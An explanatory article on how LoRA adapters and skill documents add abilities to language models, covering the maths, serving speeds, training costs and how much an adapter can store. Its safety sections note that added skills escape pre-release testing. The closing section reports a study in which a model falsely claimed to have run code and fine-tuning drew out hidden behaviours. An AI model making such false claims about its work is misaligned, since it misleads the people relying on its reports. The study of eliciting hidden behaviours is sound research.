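# Loadable skills in AI: how adapters and skill files add abilities to a model, and what this means for safety

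## What does it mean for an AI system to load a skill?

A loadable skill is a file that gives an AI model a specialised ability for as long as the file is in use. The file holds either extra numbers that change how the model computes or written instructions that the model reads before it acts. The original model doesn't change, so a user can add or remove a skill in seconds. Developers use these files to adapt one general model to many jobs, such as reviewing code or filling in PDF forms, without building a new model for each.

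In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, on 134 games of ALFWorld. In this text-based game, the player gives commands to complete a household errand, such as finding a mug, heating it and putting it on a shelf, within a limited number of moves. The model won about a quarter of the games. The researchers then attached a small file of extra numbers, which they had produced by training on 1,477 games played by an expert, and the same model won 109 of the 134 games, or 81%.

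The gain was uneven across games. With the file attached, the model won every game that involved fetching, cleaning, heating or cooling a single object. It lost all 17 games that required two objects, although it had won about four of those without the file. So "skill" here means something fairly narrow, and loading one can take away something the model could do before.

### Weights, adapters and skill documents

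A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, are learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. A training algorithm adjusts the weights as the model makes mistakes on examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first large training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. All later training is called post-training. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images.

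Ordinary fine-tuning overwrites the model's weights, which mixes the new ability in with everything else. Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LatentSkill* that this makes the ability hard to update, remove or combine with others. An adapter avoids this problem because it is a small set of extra weights, stored in a separate file, that changes the model's behaviour only while attached. Training adjusts only the adapter's weights. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores each change to a large table of weights as the product of two much smaller tables. The adapters that Yu and colleagues made for Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, hold 21.8 million numbers each, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the model.

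The model that receives the skill is called the base model. This term causes some confusion because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for a model that has only been through its first training run, while in work on adapters it means only a model whose own weights stay unchanged. For example, Swadha and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as their base, although it had already been through post-training.

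Written skills work differently, by adding text to the model's prompt, and are mostly used by agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act over many steps. At each step, the model's prompt contains the task, a record of what has happened so far and any standing instructions. A skill document is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads when they are relevant to a task. It is usually a few hundred to a few thousand words long.

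The AI company Anthropic published a format for these documents that several rival products have since adopted. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) likens writing one to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Each skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. When the agent starts up, its prompt includes the name and a short description of each installed skill, but not the full file. If a task seems to match a description, the agent opens the full file, which may point to others. In Anthropic's example, a skill for handling PDFs keeps its instructions for filling in forms in a separate file, which the agent opens only when there is a form to fill in. The folder also includes a small program that lists a form's fields. The agent can run it without reading the program or the PDF into the prompt.

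### Three routes to a loaded skill

One way to make an adapter is to train it on examples of a task done well, as with the household-game adapter. The examples can come from people, a stronger model, or the base model itself with a skill document in its prompt. In the last case, the adapter is trained to reproduce the base model's answers without the document.

Another way to load a skill is to put the document in the prompt and leave it there. This requires no training and changes no weights, so the same text works with any model that can follow it, including models that a company serves only over the internet. But it makes the prompt longer. In Yu and colleagues' runs of the household game, the prompt averaged about 1,210 tokens (word fragments) per step with the skill document and 440 without it. If skills are left as files instead of pasted into the prompt, the agent has to open them,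 and it may not. Swadha and colleagues left skills as files for an agent built on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, and the agent opened them in only about half the runs.

The newest route combines the other two by turning a document into an adapter. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, takes in the document and produces the adapter, and the text is then left out of the prompt. Ye and Ren (2021), in *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description*, built an early version that worked from short task descriptions. One advantage, described in *vSFT* (2026), is that people can store and edit the skill as ordinary language and turn it into weights only when they need it. Yu and colleagues tried all three routes on one base model, and the model won the most household games with the generated adapters.

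### Making a skill and loading it

Loading a skill is always quick, but making one may take an afternoon or a lot of computation, depending on the method. Descriptions of "instant" skills tend to conflate the two.

| Route | What someone has to make | What loading involves |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on examples | A set of examples, then a training run for each new skill | Attaching the file to its base model |
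| Document in the prompt | A text, often after several rounds of testing | Reading the text, which then stays in the prompt |
| Adapter generated from a document | A hypernetwork, once; after that, a text for each new skill | One pass through the hypernetwork, then attaching the file |

*vSFT* describes generated adapters as available instantly, with no additional training, even for tasks the hypernetwork wasn't trained on. This is true of each new adapter, but the hypernetwork itself has to be trained first. Yu and colleagues trained theirs on about 171,000 skill documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, and then on 737 records of a stronger model carrying out tasks. They went through each set ten times on eight high-end Nvidia chips. That is a tiny amount of training compared with what a leading model needs, but it is still a research project.

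Much of the effort in training an adapter goes into the examples. Yu and colleagues also trained a separate adapter for each skill, using 237 game records split among five household skills, and these adapters beat the bare model by only two or three percentage points. Swadha and colleagues had 1,477 games for one adapter and gained more than 50 points. The two teams used different base models, so the comparison is loose, but the number of examples is an obvious possible explanation for the gap.

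Documents are often the easier option, but good ones still take work. Anthropic advises writers to run the agent on representative tasks first, find where it fails, and then add instructions a few at a time. Swadha and colleagues had AI agents write documents for the household game. Agents that saw only a task description and the resulting scores, and could not watch a model play, wrote instructions that cut the base model's success rate from 25% to 11%. In the more successful set-up, the writing agent revised its drafts over up to five rounds, testing them on 60 practice games.

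Yu and colleagues' system produces each adapter once, stores it, and attaches it when a task requires it. Anyone who later receives the file only has to load it, without repeating the work of making it. A single multiplier sets how strongly the adapter acts, and setting it to zero restores the original model.

### Where the idea comes from

Writers on the future of AI described shared skill modules well before anyone could build one for a language model. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys the ways a mind running on a computer might outdo a human one through hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, and lists skill transfer among the advantages of co-operation. Sotala argues that if a digital mind can be copied whole, part of it can be copied too. Once one mind had mastered a skill, it could pass the finished module to all the others,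 whereas every human student has to start from the beginning. Sotala cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) for the extreme version, in which a population of minds outsources all its abilities to a handful of shared modules and learns very little for itself.

Sotala's claim holds only "to the extent that skills can be modularized". The paper's closing discussion returns to this condition, noting that skill transfer and several other advantages rely on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. Sotala grants that they may not be. Intelligent behaviour might arise from the interaction of many parts in a way that nobody can trace back to any one of them, in which case there would be no separate module to extract and transfer.

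Houlsby and colleagues had a more modest aim when they introduced the first adapters for language models in 2019. They wanted to fit one large model to many tasks while training only a few extra weights. Later adapters partly satisfy Sotala's condition. The household skill fits into a file of its own, but adding the file disturbed the rest of the model's play, as the two-object games show. The file also works only with the model it was made for, because its numbers are corrections to that model's particular weights. "All the others" therefore means only the copies of that one model, though a popular model may have a great many.

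Written skills transfer between models much better than adapters do, though the new model must be able to do what they describe. Swadha and colleagues tested written skills for calculating fees under a set of rules. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 96% of the answers right with one of these skills, while a much smaller model never got far above 50% with any of them. The smaller model did better with an adapter trained on 2,000 examples.

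Training an adapter finds numbers that work, and nobody has to know why they work. People can therefore make and share adapters long before they can interpret them. Sotala expected otherwise, treating understanding a mind and modifying it as more or less a single requirement.

### Why this matters for safety

A model's abilities may change after a developer tests it, because someone can load a file that adds new ones. Anyone who has the file can copy it, so an ability that took one person effort to create can spread to every model that can use the file.

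Developers do most of their safety testing on a model before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on such tests do not reliably predict how a system will perform, or what risks it will pose, in real use. Loadable skills add a separate difficulty because people run the model together with a file that may not have existed during testing. Even a perfect test of the model alone would not cover that combination.

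How much control the developer keeps depends on how it released the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it on a private machine, including by attaching any compatible adapter. The developer cannot see this use or recall the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor use and decide which adapters, if any, run there. Its customers can still supply skill documents, since these are just text added to the model's input.

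Most skills people load are as mundane as the PDF example, and it is useful that they are easy to load. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) list rapid adaptation to new needs as one benefit of digital minds that are easy to modify. They also warn that this ease of modification could do harm, and one safeguard they suggest is to restrict the deployment of extreme powers of persuasion initially, until people have finer-grained defences. Such a restriction is easier to enforce when the ability belongs to a few large models with known owners than when it comes in a small file that anyone can copy.

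## How does a small file of weights change a model, and how fast can it be loaded?

An adapter adjusts a model's weights while the model runs. The adjustments can affect nearly every part of the model, yet the file that stores them may be hundreds of times smaller than the model. The file can be this small because the adjustments have to follow a simple pattern.

### The formula

Most of a language model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. At each stage of its computation, the model multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a matrix, W, to get a new list, Wx. Each number in Wx is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with entries of W as the weights. If x has k numbers and Wx has d, W has d rows and k columns.

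Ordinary fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is a table of changes with as many entries as W. Fine-tuning a model separately for ten tasks therefore produces ten full-size models. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, each copy takes 350 GB.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, suspected that the changes needed for a new task were much simpler than this. Earlier research had found that a language model can still learn well when training may move its weights in only a limited number of directions. They therefore forced the changes to be the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

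W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product has d rows and k columns, the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The rank, r, is often 8 or 16 when d and k are in the thousands. The constant α sets the strength of the correction.

In the simplest case, rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so each entry of BA is one number from B times one number from A. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, 2,000 numbers determine a million changes. Training can't adjust those changes independently, because every row of BA is a multiple of A. A rank-8 adapter adds up eight such tables, which allows more varied changes but makes the adapter eight times as large.

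The model can compute the corrections to Wx without building the full table of changes. It first multiplies x by A, which reduces thousands of numbers to r, and then multiplies the result by B, which expands it into a full-length list of corrections. Roughly, A picks out a few patterns in the input, and B determines how the output shifts when those patterns appear.

Training adjusts A and B and leaves W alone. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from the unmodified base model. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the training signal for each is multiplied by the other.

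Developers choose α before training, and 8, 16 and 32 are common values. Because α is divided by r, they can try a different rank without retuning everything else. Whoever loads the finished adapter can still change α. Halving it halves every correction. Setting it to zero restores the base model, because the second term of the formula disappears and only W is left.

Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried on GPT-3, although the model's matrices can have a rank as high as 12,288. They put adapters only on the attention matrices, which bring in information from elsewhere in the text. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tested ranks from 1 to 512. In these experiments, adapters on the feed-forward matrices, which process each position in the text separately and contain most of the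 weights, did better than attention adapters of about the same size. With adapters on every matrix, LoRA matched full fine-tuning until the training data exceeded the adapter's capacity.

### A worked example

For one matrix, B contains d × r numbers and A contains r × k, so an adapter needs r × (d + k). Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with seven large matrices.

| Matrix in each layer | Numbers in (k) | Numbers out (d) | Adapter numbers per unit of rank (d + k) |
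|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention: query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Attention: key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention: value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention: output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Feed-forward: gate | 4,096 | 12,288 | 16,384 |
| Feed-forward: up | 4,096 | 12,288 | 16,384 |
| Feed-forward: down | 12,288 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| **Total** | | | **75,776** |

At rank 8, the adapter has 75,776 × 8 × 36 numbers, or about 21.8 million. This matches the size of the adapters that Yu and colleagues generated for the household game. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, the file is about 44 MB. The model is about 16 GB at the same precision, or some 375 times larger.

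Most of the saving comes from the biggest matrices. The "gate" matrix has about 50 million entries, and its rank-8 adapter has 131,072.

Some adapters are larger, since size grows in proportion to rank. Thinking Machines Lab's rank-256 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, had 700 million numbers each, or about 1.4 GB at 16 bits per number.

### Loading times

To load an adapter, a computer copies these numbers to the chip that runs the model, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). If the file is already in main memory and the connection to the GPU carries 25 GB per second, copying 44 MB takes just under 2 milliseconds. Copying all of Qwen3-8B over the same connection would take about two-thirds of a second.

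In practice, loading an adapter involves overhead. *Predictive-LoRA* (2025) reports a loading time of 45 milliseconds in vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. Its own system cut this to 8 milliseconds by predicting which adapters users would request and fetching them early. The predictions were right 86% of the time on average, and less often on weekend evenings, when usage was more sporadic.

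Loading time depends largely on where the file is stored. In tests for *Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving* (2025), copying adapters from main memory to the GPU barely delayed the response, but reading them from disk was slow. Downloading an adapter takes even longer. At 100 megabits per second, a 44 MB file takes about three and a half seconds.

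*Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports on 27,415 adapter loads at an image-generation service. The average load took 4.4 seconds, and one in a hundred took more than 8.2 seconds. Users may not notice much of this delay, because a request took 23.6 seconds even without an adapter and the service can load the file while it does other work. Requests with one adapter took 39.2 seconds, so loading explains less than a third of the added time. The service also has to combine the adapter with the model's weights.

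Switching adapters partway through a long conversation causes another delay. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new word. These results depend on the weights used to compute them. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Parametric Skills* that changing adapters can therefore make the stored results invalid, so the model has to reprocess the conversation before it can answer. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) addresses this with a type of adapter that can reuse results from before the switch. Similarly, if an agent removes or replaces a skill document that it read earlier, everything stored after that point becomes invalid.

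### Attaching, folding in and swapping

Once the adapter's weights are on the GPU, they can be used in two ways. If the adapter is attached, the model computes Wx and the correction separately for each token, then adds them. If the adapter is folded in, a program computes W′ once and writes it over W, and the model then runs without a separate correction step.

Folding was a large part of LoRA's appeal in 2021, because older adapters slowed models down. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019), Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues inserted small new layers into BERT, a Google language model. Each new layer compressed a list of numbers, applied a nonlinear function and expanded the list again. On a set of nine language tasks, the adapters averaged 80.0 points against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, and each task added only 3.6% to the model's weights. But the GPU had to finish each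 inserted layer before it could start on the next part of the model. Hu and colleagues found that a single short request to GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model, took 20 to 30% longer with inserted layers, while 32 longer requests handled at once took only 2 or 3% longer.

Houlsby and colleagues' adapter layers contain a nonlinear function, so they cannot be merged into the existing weights. LoRA has no such function. Its correction is a matrix of the same shape as the original weight matrix W, so it can be added directly to W. The merged model has as many weights as the original and runs at the same speed.

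The disadvantage is that folding overwrites the base model. To switch skills, a program has to subtract BA and add the product for the new adapter, and rounding can leave the recovered weights slightly different from the originals. Someone who receives only the folded model can't do the subtraction, because they don't have the separate adapter file. An attached adapter leaves W unchanged, so a program can remove the skill by skipping the correction.

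Users can also replace one attached adapter with another while the model is running. Hugging Face's *Hotswapping adapters*, a page in the documentation for its adapter software, describes a function that writes the new adapter's weights into the memory that held the old ones. This is usually faster than deleting one adapter and loading the next. It also saves time if the user has compiled the model (converted it into a faster program for a particular chip), because the swap doesn't require compiling it again.

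The function only properly supports LoRA, and the new adapter must apply to some or all of the same layers as the old one. Hugging Face recommends starting with the adapter that covers the most layers. If the adapters have different ranks, the user has to prepare the compiled model for the highest rank in advance.

### Many users, many adapters

A company may have thousands of customers who each want a different skill on the same model. Storing a separate fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B for each of 1,000 customers would take about 16,000 GB, while storing one base model and 1,000 rank-8 adapters would take about 60 GB.

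Folding also prevents a GPU from batching requests that need different skills, because the model can have only one adapter folded in at a time. GPUs work efficiently when they process many requests together. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gets around this by splitting the computation in two. The GPU multiplies every request in the batch by W in one operation, which is most of the computation. It then computes each request's correction with that request's own adapter and adds it to the result. The system keeps all the adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs. While the GPU is computing, the system fetches the adapters for the next batch of queued requests.

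Sheng and colleagues tested S-LoRA on one Nvidia A100 chip, using a seven-billion-weight Llama model and rank-8 adapters. The system handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Keeping complete fine-tuned copies of the model on the chip yielded 2.04 requests per second with five copies and ran out of memory with 100. Folding an adapter into the model's weights was faster than S-LoRA's method when there was only one adapter, but not with more than two, because the chip spent too much time switching between them.

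Recent measurements suggest that using many adapters at once slows a model more than earlier tests indicated. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a September 2026 version of vLLM on an Nvidia H100, a newer chip, with batches of 256 requests. When the number of adapters in the batch rose from 8 to 128, the time taken to add one token to every response rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for a three-billion-weight model and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds for a seven-billion-weight one. Users of either model would see their answers appear at less than half the speed.

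The two results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Sheng and colleagues varied how many adapters were available, but only a limited number were in use at once, which is why their throughput stopped falling after about 100 adapters. Li and colleagues varied how many were in use at once. So a company can offer a large catalogue of skills cheaply, provided that its customers don't all want different ones at the same time.

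Much of the slowdown Li and colleagues found was avoidable. vLLM assigned each adapter enough GPU work to cover the entire batch, so an adapter that served ten of the 256 requests got sixteen blocks of work when it needed one. Matching the work more closely to each adapter's number of requests made the system about 2.3 to 2.4 times faster with 128 adapters.

Li and colleagues gained more speed by detaching adapters before the model had finished its answer. Together, the two changes made the system 2.6 times faster for the smaller model and three times faster for the larger one, but lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points. How early an adapter can be detached depends on the task. On multiple-choice medical questions, the smaller model scored 45% without an adapter and 53% with one. Using the adapter only while the model processed the question gave almost no benefit. Keeping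 it on for one more step brought accuracy to within 0.6 points of the result with the adapter on throughout, presumably because the start of the answer usually determines which option the model selects. Detaching the adapter early reduced accuracy more on maths and science questions.

Adapters with higher ranks also need more computation, so they take up more of the processing time that adapters share. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a system that uses rank and demand to assign adapters to machines. The system handled up to twice as many requests as S-LoRA.

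Serving adapters separately also lets an organisation decide who gets which one. Fleshman and Van Durme's *AdapterSwap* gives the example of a hospital where a cardiologist and someone in the finance office ask the same model what an average cardiac visit costs. The system can use an adapter trained on patient records for the cardiologist but not for the finance worker. In the paper's experiments, which used web pages instead of hospital records, models were much worse at completing a document without the adapter trained on it. If the organisation later has to delete some of the data, it needs to retrain only the adapter that used it.

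### What it costs to train an adapter

Training an adapter takes less computation than full fine-tuning, but the reduction is proportionally smaller than the reduction in file size, because the model still has to process every example with all its weights. For an N-by-N weight matrix W, Thinking Machines Lab counts about 3N² multiplications per token in full fine-tuning: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the training signal back to earlier layers, and N² to work out how W should change. LoRA avoids the last of these and adds 6Nr for its own two matrices. When the rank r is small compared with N, the total is slightly more than two-thirds of the computation for full fine-tuning.

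LoRA saves more memory than computation. In full fine-tuning, the training program keeps several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB by adjusting only A and B. According to Thinking Machines Lab, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. Anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model therefore has nearly enough to train an adapter for it.

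People without the hardware can rent it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* listed these prices for LoRA training in mid-November 2026:

| Base model | Total weights | Price per million training tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | $1.46 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | $32.00 |

The household game gives an idea of what a whole skill might cost at these prices. Zhao and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-8B in one pass over 41,686 examples of single moves. The adapter raised the model's success rate from 57% to 91% over 274 games. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, including the record of earlier moves, training would have used about 83 million tokens and cost about $37. The same number of tokens would cost about $2,700 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, one of the largest open-weight models.

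Training time can be estimated in a similar way. An adapter for Qwen3-8B takes around 33 billion arithmetic operations per token to train. At 400 trillion operations per second, a plausible sustained rate for an H100, one chip would process 83 million tokens in just under two hours. Larger datasets take longer. Fleshman and Van Durme trained each of their adapters on tens of thousands of documents, with ten passes through the data, and needed tens of hours on one A100.

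These figures leave out the cost of collecting the examples and of any failed attempts.

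## Does the file teach the model something new or bring out what it already had?

In *LatentSkill*, loading a small adapter raised Qwen3-8B's success rate in the household game from 44% to 74% on one set of games and from 47% to 69% on another. The adapter may store something the model lacked, such as facts or a procedure. Or it may only make the model use abilities it had already picked up in its first training run. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "teaching" and the second "eliciting".

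Testing the model without the adapter can't show whether an ability is hidden or missing, because the model fails the test either way. But the difference affects how easily someone could add a dangerous ability. Donoway and colleagues point out that a person with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden ability, while teaching a new one takes more information. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have brought out hidden abilities in many cases, sometimes long after a model's release.

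The two accounts make different predictions:

| | If the adapter stores the skill | If the adapter brings the skill out |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter size | Grows with the amount of new material | Can be tiny, even for a complicated skill |
| Training data | Has to cover everything the skill involves | A few examples may be enough |
| Weaker base models | Gain about as much as stronger ones, if the adapter has room | Gain less, because they have less to bring out |

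An adapter can also do some of each.

### Thirteen numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small an adapter could get before it stopped working. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. In this kind of training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. The model scored 76% before training, 91% with an adapter of 13 numbers, and 95% with one of 120.

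An ordinary LoRA adapter can't be nearly this small. Even at rank 1, an adapter for a model of about this size has around three million numbers. Morris and colleagues' version borrows almost everything from the base model:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the two directions in which the original matrix W acts most strongly. The P's are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the v's, and many matrices in the model share the same v's, which reduces the total number of trained values to 13.

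At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, enough to store the alphabet as plain text. That is too little space for a method for solving word problems, let alone the arithmetic and English needed to apply it, so nearly all of the skill must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

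The size of the gain is less certain, because some of the 15 points on GSM8K may come from how the researchers ran the test. A second set of results in the same paper, with a baseline from another team's tests, puts the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the 13-number version at 91.8%. Still, training 13 numbers raised the average across six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

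The results also varied between base models, as the elicitation account predicts. Smaller Qwen models needed larger adapters. Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to do equally well, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in its first training run. All these experiments were on maths, so they don't show that 13 numbers would be enough for other skills.

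### Why reinforcement learning needs so little room

When Morris and colleagues trained on worked solutions instead, the model reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. They think this is because a model trained to reproduce a solution has to learn all of its wording, relevant or not, while the only feedback in reinforcement learning is which attempts succeeded.

Thinking Machines Lab estimates that each attempt in reinforcement learning supplies at most about one bit of information if it is simply marked right or wrong. In one of the lab's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, so training supplied at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 KB. A rank-1 adapter for that model, Llama-3.1-8B, has about three million numbers, more than enough to hold this information. As expected, rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning. The lab chose Llama because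 Qwen's earlier training included material that improves its maths, which would have made it harder to tell what reinforcement learning had added.

By the same argument, a model that never succeeds at a task learns nothing from it, because every attempt gets the same score. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a task the model already gets right at least occasionally.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, tested adapters on knowledge the model could not already have, by hiding secret numbers in some of the training answers. Adapters trained on the answers stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets. Adapters trained by reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so got no reward for it.

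### When adapters fall behind

In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether LoRA was worse than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) compared the two methods on Llama-2-7B and found that whether LoRA was worse depended on the training data.

One dataset was 20 billion tokens of raw Python code. After training on it, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of short programming problems, while the best adapter reached 22.4%. Full fine-tuning had come close to the adapter's score after a fifth of the data. Another dataset had about 110,000 programming questions with answers. Trained on this, a rank-16 adapter reached 35.8% after four passes and a rank-64 adapter 41.7%, but a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning at just under 50%.

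On maths questions, rank 64 was nearly enough. Biderman and colleagues suggest that maths problems written in English were closer than code to what the model had already learned. If so, an adapter needs a higher rank when the base model has learned less about the subject.

The adapters preserved the model's other abilities better than full fine-tuning did. After the raw-code training, the model with the rank-256 adapter averaged 61.7% on tests of common sense and school science, compared with 54.5% for the fully fine-tuned model. The advantage was much smaller after maths training.

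In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions or worked reasoning. An adapter that was too small for its training data kept learning, but more slowly. LoRA also sometimes did worse than full fine-tuning when each training step used a large batch of examples, and raising the rank didn't fix this.

### How much can an adapter hold?

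Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies and measured how many of the facts they retained. The models stored about two bits per weight when each fact came up 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it came up 100 times. At two bits per weight, the 21.8 million weights in the household game adapter could hold 43.6 million bits, or about 5 MB, although the file takes up 44 MB.

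Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is for whole models in their first training run. Tan and colleagues measured adapters by making them memorise random tokens, and got 2.0 to 3.4 bits per number. The highest figure came from a very small base model. Two Qwen2.5 models gave 2.0 to 2.5, so 5 MB is a reasonable estimate, though not a strict limit.

To compare this with written material, we need to estimate how much information a text contains. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) uses two rules of thumb, one bit per character for English and ten bits per word for the simplified English of maintenance manuals. At six characters per word, including the space, the first rule gives six bits per word, so the range is six to ten.

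| Content | Approximate information |
|---|---:|
| Skill document of 1,000 words | 1 KB |
| Manual of 400 pages (160,000 words) | 120–200 KB |
| **Rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-8B** | **5 MB** |
| Ten years of professional reading (75 million words) | 56–94 MB |
| Qwen3-8B itself, at two bits per weight | 2 GB |

The adapter has room for between 25 and 45 manuals. The professional in the table reads for two hours every working day at 250 words a minute, and the adapter could hold less than a tenth of that text. This comparison is rough. People forget much of what they read, and many books repeat each other, so a professional's specialised knowledge might fit in a larger adapter. But professionals also rely on language, general education and experience they didn't get from books.

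The base model can supply some of the knowledge a skill needs, so an adapter only has to store the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with seven billion weights has room for all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

In practice, adapters store much less than the estimate allows. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters on invented phone numbers and on false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". The adapters learned this material, so they can store something new. But accuracy fell as the researchers added entries, and low-rank adapters began to fail first, even though the largest set was only 20,000 tokens.

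Back and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on recent research papers, then tested it with questions about them. It scored nearly twice as well when the training data consisted of questions and answers instead of the original text. Someone who wants to load a manual into an adapter may have to turn it into questions and answers first.

Biderman and colleagues' results partly fit this picture. Memorising a dataset takes very roughly one bit per token, so 20 billion tokens of code would take about 20 billion bits. A rank-256 adapter for Llama-2-7B has about 640 million numbers and could hold only about 1.3 billion bits. However, the programming questions came to only 73 million tokens, and a rank-16 adapter should have had just enough room for them, but it still did much worse than a rank-256 adapter. A few passes through the data are probably not enough to fill an adapter, given that Allen-Zhu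 and Li's models had to be trained on each fact 1,000 times.

For pure storage, the quality of the base model matters little. Back and colleagues found only minimal improvement between Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and eight billion weights. Tan and colleagues attached adapters to a network with random weights. Once training could also adjust the overall scale of its output, this network stored 3.23 bits per adapter number, compared with 2.96 for a network that had already been trained. The storage account predicts this result, but the random network was only reciting random tokens. To use what an adapter stores, a model has to understand questions and reason about them, which a random network cannot do.

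### Experiments that separate the two accounts

Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much useful information a model takes from its training data. Before each training example, they record how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's current predictions. The number is small if the model already considers that answer likely. They add up these costs and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

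Information learned = (total cost of the training answers, each measured before the model trains on it) − n × (average cost of a new answer after training)

Here n is the number of training examples. If the answers are random, the result is about zero even if the model memorises them all, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples.

A single example is sometimes enough to bring out what a model already has. If the model knows 1,000 rules and only has to find out which one applies, it needs about ten bits of information, which one example may supply. Teaching a model something new is slower because the examples have to cover all the material. If a skill consists of 100 separate facts and each example contains one at random, it takes about 520 examples on average to cover them all.

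Part of any early improvement may come from the model learning the expected answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

*Bits That Count* applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Controlled experiments tied the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern for the number of weights trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights achieved up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands achieved 95%. This held across several kinds of task, so the 13-number result seems less likely to be specific to maths.

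In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a test for hidden behaviour. Earlier researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained it on examples of each behaviour, adjusting only 5% of an adapter's numbers. The false claims about code reached 64% of their level with the whole adapter trained, while the other two behaviours didn't appear. When they trained the whole adapter, the model learned all three behaviours, so the contrast disappeared.

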